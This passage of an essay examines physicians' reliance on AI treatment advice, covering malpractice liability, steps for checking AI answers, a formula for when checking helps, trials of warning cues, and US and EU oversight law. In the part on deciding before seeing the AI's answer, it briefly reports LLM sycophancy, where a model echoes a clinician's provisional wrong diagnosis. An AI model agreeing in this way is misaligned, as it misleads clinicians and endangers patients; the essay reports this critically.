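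Self-reports still have some value. Danish physicians who ignored the AI's urine-infection results often wrote that they distrusted the tool, which was consistent with their decisions. Researchers could learn more by giving physicians some wrong advice, asking them afterwards how much it had influenced them, and comparing their accounts with their choices.

### Who is liable when the advice injures a patient

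Courts have decided very little about this. In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, Mello finds little evidence of claims over software-related injuries, so lawyers mostly reason from older rules. An injured patient must generally prove that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, usually through negligence, and that the breach caused her injury.

The physician is the most obvious defendant. The seamstress could argue that a competent physician would have looked up an unfamiliar drug before prescribing it. Her physician might reply that colleagues also follow AI advice without checking it, which could help where courts judge physicians by customary practice. It would help less under the American Law Institute's 2024 restatement of malpractice law, which Mello quotes. Under that standard, physicians must provide the care their profession regards as competent, and they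 cannot defend deficient care by showing that many others provide it too. Restatements influence American courts but do not bind them.

In England, a physician is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the physician's practice (the *Bolam* test) and that opinion stands up to logical scrutiny (*Bolitho*). Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under these tests a physician need not follow an AI system merely because it is more accurate on average. In Berz's view, such a duty could arise only if using the system for the patient were lawful and appropriate, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence had endorsed the system, and the physician could understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

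Conversely, Berz considers it reasonable at first sight to follow an endorsed system within its intended scope, as long as the physician heeds its stated limits and the patient's circumstances. A physician who followed a general LLM would usually lack that protection, because no such body has endorsed it for choosing drugs. Judges may not accept this argument about how they should apply existing tests. Berz also notes that courts may more readily infer negligence from missing records when the defendant had a duty to keep them. Mello advises clinicians to document what they asked, what the AI answered and why they accepted or rejected it. Such a note would protect physicians only if they had checked the advice, since it would otherwise reveal that they hadn't.

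Fear of liability can also lead physicians to reject good advice. A legal analysis described in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* concluded that the safest use of medical AI was to confirm what a physician already meant to do, because the law protects those who follow the standard of care. A physician who followed this reasoning would ignore the AI when it recommended something better than the physician's own plan. Ignoring AI may also become legally riskier as its use becomes standard. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that ignoring an accurate system could itself be negligent. Jordanian law doesn't specify who is liable for wrong AI advice, and a psychiatrist interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* compared deciding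 with AI to "standing on sand".

A hospital can be liable for the negligence of physicians it employs, and may also be liable for how it introduced the AI. Mello imagines a hospital that replaces nurses' routine sepsis screening with an AI alarm. The alarm does not go off for Mr Park, whose baseline vital signs were unusual, and he dies. Mello asks whether the hospital should have told its nurses to use the alarm only as a supplement to routine screening, and what it had told them about the alarm's performance. A patient of the physician with 90 seconds could ask similar questions about the schedule.

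The developer is harder to hold liable. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which American courts apply to drugs and devices, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by giving the physician adequate warnings, and the physician must then inform the patient. According to *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, the doctrine may also protect AI developers when a physician stands between the system and the patient. Mello adds that courts may not treat AI as a product, or may find that its developer owes patients no duty when a clinician makes the final decision.

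Contracts can protect developers further. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* cites *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* as an example of a useful contractual defence. The licence for a program used to prevent heart disease made clear that the clinic kept final responsibility for interpreting scans. The developer of an LLM that recommends drugs could include a similar clause, though the case did not involve such a model.

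A pending case, *Winters v. OpenAI*, may clarify when a chatbot's developer is liable. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the case combines product-liability claims with California's new laws on AI in health, and that a court has grouped it with other ChatGPT suits in San Francisco. Because the case targets the developer directly, a ruling may not settle liability when a physician reads the advice first. In Europe, *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* notes that Directive 2024/2853 extends product liability to software manufacturers, including AI developers. The seamstress would still need a court to find that leaving a side effect out of an answer makes the system defective.

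### Blame without control

Critics of these rules say that the physician takes the blame for a system she cannot control. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* explains that under a 2018 Japanese government notice, AI is only a tool and the physician bears final responsibility for the diagnosis. The paper raises the question of what should happen if a physician spots an abnormality but withdraws the finding because the AI detected none, and the patient is harmed. Under the notice, the physician is responsible, however strongly the AI influenced her. Stanford HAI, a research institute, similarly warns that tools with a person in the loop may be more likely to create liability for hospitals and practitioners.

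*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* criticizes the learned intermediary doctrine, which assumes that the physician is well placed to evaluate a product's risks. The paper argues that when an LLM invents a convincing chain of evidence, a physician at work is less able than the developer to detect the failure. This argument is persuasive when the physician has only 90 seconds, or when no available test can confirm the LLM's prediction. It is much less persuasive for the seamstress's drug, because the physician could have opened the prescribing information without understanding the LLM, and the developer never saw the answer before it reached the physician.

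Mello uses the term "catch opportunity" for the chance that somebody will intercept an error before it does harm. This is a better test of blame than whether a human was formally in charge. The seamstress's physician had a good opportunity and wasted it, so it is fair to blame that physician. The physician with 90 seconds had almost no opportunity, so the hospital that set her schedule deserves more of the blame. A developer has a different kind of control because it can measure how often its system leaves out serious side effects and reduce that rate for every patient at once.

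More than one of them can be at fault. *Beyond Automation* argues that sharing responsibility doesn't remove it, and that courts should assess a defective product, a failing organisation and a careless professional separately. One of Dreher's trainees thought responsibility could be shared only if a manufacturer accepted legal liability for its system's answers. A licence like HeartWise's disclaims that liability. The physician with 90 seconds would probably have to prove how little time she had, so staffing rotas and workload figures might matter more to her defence than how the AI works.

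## What independent verification takes, and when it helps

Physicians cannot check AI treatment advice properly with 90 seconds for each patient, but with ten minutes they usually can if they know where to look. They also have to look for what the advice leaves out, because most of the potentially severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions.

### The steps of a check

1. Before opening the AI's answer, write down a plan for the patient and what matters most to her.
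2. Compare the facts about the patient in the AI's answer with her record.
3. Look up the drug in its label (the official prescribing information) or a current guideline, and test the dose, side effects, contraindications and interactions.
4. List the alternatives, including other drugs and no drug, and see which ones the answer left out.
5. Find out who took part in the studies behind the recommendation, and whether this patient resembles them.

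If the seamstress's physician had done this, their note might have read, "Lower the risk of relapse, unsure which drug. Aged 78, sews for a living." Even without naming a drug, the note contains the two facts about her that the AI's explanation failed to address. Comparing the AI's answer with her record catches errors like the electromyogram that was not in the case file. It would find nothing wrong here, because the AI system had her age and illness right, so a physician who stopped at this step would be reassured for no good reason.

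The label then shows that 4 in every 100 patients develop lasting nerve damage in their hands. The physician should read the whole list of warnings, because searching only for the side effects that the AI mentioned would miss any it left out. The label might also list a lower dose for people with failing kidneys, or an interaction with something else the patient takes.

A guideline would show the physician what else they could offer her, including no drug, since 70 of 100 patients would stay well for two years without it. The trial report shows that nobody over 75 took part. The physician can't fill that gap but can tell her about it. They may well still recommend the same drug, but she would then decide knowing what it could do to her hands.

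If a physician has time for only one step, reading the label is the one to keep, at least for an unfamiliar drug. It also takes less work for later patients, because a physician who has read about the nerve damage once has to repeat only the parts that depend on the individual. Ordinary prescribing software can help with those. In guidance reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the example of a program that warns against prescribing certain beta-blockers to a patient with asthma. Such a program could warn against ciprofloxacin for a patient with myasthenia gravis, but it would not account for the seamstress's occupation.

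*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A clinic could make checking easier by putting links to drug labels and its main guidelines beside the AI tool.

### Why a laboratory result is different

Physicians act on laboratory results every day without checking them. They don't rerun the sample when a report gives a potassium level of 4.0, for example. A critic might fairly ask why AI advice deserves more suspicion, especially if the system is right more often than the physician.

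Physicians can rely on a laboratory's potassium result partly because other people have already checked the laboratory's work. Its staff run samples with known values through the analyser, and regulators oversee the equipment. Under FDA's guidance, software that calculates a potassium level from an analyser's signal is a medical device. Software that recommends a treatment from a patient's notes can fall outside device regulation if, among other conditions, it enables the professional to review the basis for its advice. For such software, American law therefore leaves the physician to do some of the checking that regulators and laboratory staff do for a potassium level.

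A good track record is also better evidence of reliability for an analyser than for an LLM, because an analyser measures the same thing in every sample. An LLM will answer almost any question. Bengio and colleagues describe the capabilities of general-purpose AI as "jagged", because leading systems can excel at difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. So a hundred sound answers about blood pressure are weak evidence that the next answer, about a rare cancer drug, is complete.

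Physicians question laboratory results that don't fit the patient. They often take a second sample when someone who looks well has a dangerously high potassium level, because blood cells damaged during the draw can leak potassium and raise the reading. But the AI answer in the seamstress's case fit her well enough, and nothing about her would have suggested that it left out a side effect.

The objection holds for some AI systems. The classifier for diabetic eye disease performs one task, and researchers have measured its error rate. A clinic with similar patients could reasonably treat its output like a laboratory result. But familiarity alone is not enough, since clinicians still accepted some wrong electrocardiogram readings in the study that *Black Box Warning* cites.

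### When checking makes treatment more accurate

A check can also make treatment worse, because the physician may replace right advice with something else. Whether it helps overall depends on three probabilities. Let *a* be the probability that the AI's advice is right, *s* the probability that a physician who checks keeps right advice, and *r* the probability that the physician corrects wrong advice. The probability that the patient ends up with the right treatment is then:

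*a·s* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

The term *a·s* covers right advice that the physician kept, and (1 − *a*)·*r* covers wrong advice that the physician corrected. A physician who follows every recommendation without checking matches the AI's accuracy, *a*. All figures in this table are illustrative.

| AI's accuracy (*a*) | Right advice kept (*s*) | Wrong advice corrected (*r*) | Accuracy after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
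| 90% | 97% | 50% | 92.3% |
| 98% | 97% | 50% | 96.1% |
| 98% | 99.5% | 50% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 97% | 20% | 89.3% |

The same check improves the 90% system's recommendations but makes the 98% system's worse. Of 1,000 recommendations from the 90% system, 100 are wrong. The physician corrects 50 of them and wrongly changes 27 of the 900 right ones. The 98% system makes only 20 errors. The physician corrects 10 but wrongly changes about 29 right recommendations, so patients would have done better without the check. A more careful physician, who keeps 99.5% of the right recommendations, would wrongly change about five, which is fewer than the 10 errors corrected.

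Checking raises accuracy only if *a* is below *r* / (*r* + 1 − *s*). If *r* is 50%, this threshold is about 94% when *s* is 97% and about 99% when *s* is 99.5%. So as AI systems improve, checking will continue to raise accuracy only if physicians become more careful about rejecting AI advice.

An *r* of 50% may be optimistic for a physician who relies on their own judgement. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But they were judging images by eye, and a physician who checks a drug label should find a wrong dose more often, though the label won't help if the diagnosis is wrong. The value of *s* may not be near 100% either, because the physicians in Wu and colleagues' study left out many of their assistant's appropriate recommendations.

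To protect *s*, the physician should therefore depart from the AI's advice only for a specific reason, such as a contraindication on the label, a fact in the record or something the patient has said. A physician who feels uneasy about the advice has good reason to look something up, but should change the drug only if that search turns up a specific reason.

Choosing which answers to check also helps. Suppose an AI system is right in 99% of 800 routine cases and 80% of 200 unusual ones, which is 95.2% overall. If *s* is 97% and *r* is 50%, checking all 1,000 answers would lower accuracy slightly, to 94.7%. Checking only the unusual cases would raise it to 96.7%, with a fifth as many checks. The physician would have to recognise which cases are unusual, and a first prescription for a patient of 78 should count as one.

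### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally. With the 98% system, the less careful physician changes about three pieces of good advice for the worse for every error corrected. Checking could still do more good than harm if the corrected errors were, on average, more than three times as harmful as the ones introduced. Swapping one suitable blood-pressure drug for a slightly less suitable one does little damage, whereas stopping a drug that could leave a patient unable to breathe may save her life.

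This calculation also leaves out time. If each check takes five minutes, 1,000 checks take about 83 hours. With *r* at 50%, the physician spends 100 minutes for each error corrected with the 90% system and more than eight hours with the 98% system. The physician could have spent that time with other patients.

For consent, the formula's most serious gap is that it leaves out what the physician learns from checking. If the seamstress's drug was the right recommendation, a check that uncovered the nerve damage would not have changed accuracy, but she could not have given informed consent without it. Even if an AI system always recommended the right drug, the physician would still need to know the drug's material risks to explain them.

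The physician therefore has two reasons to check the advice. The choice of drug may be wrong, and the patient should hear about the risks. A very accurate system weakens the first reason but not the second, because reading the label does not by itself change the prescription. If the seamstress heard about the risk and refused the drug, her refusal might count in the formula as correct advice overturned, but she would have made the kind of decision that consent exists to protect.

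### A trial of warning signals

If physicians can't check every answer, it would help them to know which ones are most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of signals meant to identify those answers. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in using LLMs diagnosed six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of the vignettes.

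One group of physicians saw only ChatGPT's advice, while the other also saw two cues. A line at the top of the panel gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. Each recommendation below it had a numerical rating and a red, orange or green light. Reviewers who did not know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016).

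This is the most encouraging result so far for a safeguard that takes physicians almost no extra time. The gain is about half the 14-point gap between sound and partly flawed advice in the same team's earlier trial, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians. The confidence interval also includes benefits too small to matter much.

The trial cannot show which cue produced the effect, since the same physicians saw both. If the line about ChatGPT's accuracy was enough, any clinic could add it right away. A hospital would also want to know how the lights affected *s* and *r* separately, because a red light could help physicians catch a wrong diagnosis but could also make them reject sound advice.

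According to the registry entry for *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the researchers planned to have three LLMs from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rate their confidence in the recommendation, and to set the light's colour by the average. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 79% would average 88% and turn the light red. The researchers averaged the ratings of three models because any one model might be badly calibrated.

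A clinic could copy this, but it would need software that sends each case and recommendation to three models, and agreements with three companies about patient data. The physician would also have to wait for the ratings, whereas the trial used advice that the researchers had generated beforehand. The clinic would have to choose the threshold carefully, because a model's accuracy on standard tests may differ from its accuracy on the clinic's own patients.

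The lights might not work as well on genuine errors. The researchers planted the trial's errors, so the rating models had a fair chance of disagreeing with them. GPT-5.1 may rate its own errors highly, and its rating made up a third of the average. The other two models may share those errors if they learned from the same sources.

Omissions are even harder to catch because a model may rate only what the answer contains, so the seamstress's physician could easily have seen a reassuring colour. The trial tested diagnosis, so it provides no direct evidence about missing side effects.

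### Showing the AI's uncertainty

A simpler design would display only the AI's own confidence score. This takes one model and no extra software, but it works only if the score falls in cases the model is poorly equipped to handle. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes Maximin Lange, who tested LLMs on medical cases with colleagues at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They saw models make confident recommendations for patients whose context the models had never been trained on, with the same score as for a textbook case.

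A physician would most want the AI's confidence score to drop in cases like that of a 78-year-old whose drug has been tested only in younger people, but the trial's enrolment criteria would be a more dependable warning. On present evidence, a low score is a useful prompt to check the AI's advice, but physicians have little reason to skip that check when the score is high.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

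The case for writing down a plan before seeing the AI's advice rests mostly on common sense, since Xu and colleagues' adjusted comparison of the two orders was inconclusive for physicians. In a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which Bokov and colleagues summarise, AI improved diagnostic performance compared with conventional resources, both as a first opinion and as a second opinion. A hospital that requires physicians to decide first therefore shouldn't expect a large gain in accuracy from the order alone.

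Physicians who decide first can still change their minds after reading advice. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, showed 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. The physicians answered questions about risk and treatment, read advice from GPT-4 and then reconsidered their answers. The correct answer to the question about urgency was a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, the published version, reports that only 12% initially chose this answer, while 62% would have arranged a stress test within two to three days and 26% would have sent the patient home for a week. Many of the improvements after the advice were on this question.

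That study shows that physicians can commit to an answer and still accept better advice. But every physician in it answered first, so it cannot show whether the order helped. The Danish physicians also recorded an estimate first and gave the AI's result too little weight, but their tool was hypothetical and gave no reasons.

The written plan also records what the physician thought before the AI had any influence. That record loses some of its value if the physician types the plan into the prompt. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that a clinician's provisional diagnosis can steer a model towards the same wrong answer, and the model's agreement then seems to confirm the diagnosis. As ideas for testing, the paper suggests starting with a neutral question, recording both judgements separately, and only then asking the model to challenge the clinician's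 view. For the seamstress, a neutral question would be "What are the options for this patient, and what harms does each one carry?" The physician could ask about a particular drug afterwards.

### Using a second AI as the checker

A second AI system can check advice faster than any colleague, and at any hour. Bokov and colleagues tested a version of this on 190 difficult published cases. Each of eight LLMs played several specialists, who wrote separate opinions and then worked out a joint report. When the models followed a structured format, the joint reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The largest gains were in setting priorities, sticking to the facts and reasoning coherently.

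An AI judge calibrated against physicians' ratings did the scoring, and no physician used the reports to treat anyone. The members of each panel were the same model in different roles, so they probably had the same gaps in knowledge. Extra computing may explain some of the improvement. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which groups of AI agents were only moderately more accurate than single models, although they processed more than ten times as much text. They also warn that pressure to agree can suppress a correct minority view.

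That last problem is a reason to keep the second system separate from the first. Asking it to approve the first system's paragraph is a weak check for omissions, because in Fox and colleagues' study, AI judges were barely better than chance at detecting missing facts. The physician would do better to ask the second system for its own list of side effects and alternatives, then look up anything that appears on only one list.

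How much it helps to compare two AI systems' answers depends on whether the systems tend to make the same omissions. Suppose each leaves out a particular side effect in 10 of 100 answers. If their omissions are unrelated, both will leave it out in about 1 of 100. If both learned about the drug from the same incomplete articles, the figure could be close to 10. A disagreement gives the physician something specific to investigate, but the physician still needs to check the drug's label when the systems agree.

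### What American and European law require

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that recommends treatments to health professionals from medical device regulation if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. Finally, it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

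FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current, nonbinding interpretation. It recommends that developers identify the intended patients and explain in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation, in order to meet the criterion on independent review. It also recommends that the output show what relevant information about the individual patient is unknown. A tool built this way would have given the seamstress's physician a better chance of noticing that the evidence stopped at 75.

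FDA does not think that software for time-critical decisions can meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained which decisions are time-critical. The physician with 90 seconds for each patient is also unlikely to have time for review. But FDA judges urgency by the task the developer intends the software for, so using a routine prescribing tool in an overbooked clinic would probably not make it a regulated device.

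The American test also concerns what the developer makes possible, so a physician who never opens the sources does not violate it. Even a physician who reads them all may not have verified the advice independently, because the software could show excellent sources for the claim about relapse and none on nerve damage. The FDA partly addresses this by recommending that the software's inputs "do not omit material information".

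The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the EU AI Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes AI in many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. Developers must also provide the system in a way that enables these people to "remain aware" of automation bias.

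None of this applies to medical devices yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, and Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives August 2, 2028 as the new date for AI systems covered by EU medical device law. High-risk systems listed separately in the Act's Annex III, including those used in hiring and education, must comply from December 2, 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

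The rules for medicine could change again before they take effect. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a European Commission proposal from December 2025 that would exempt AI medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission add specific rules later. In its May 2026 *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, Taylor Wessing expected the coming revision of device law to settle how the two sets of rules fit together.

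A physician who consults a general chatbot may fall outside both systems, because each depends heavily on the purpose for which the developer offers the software. Even where Article 14 applies, it will be difficult to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards yet for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers have recognised automation bias.

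European lawmakers wrote a more definite rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd. Article 14 generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. It has no equivalent rule for treatment advice. Physicians whose hospital gives them an AI system that fully complies with Article 14 could still prescribe the seamstress's drug without opening its label.
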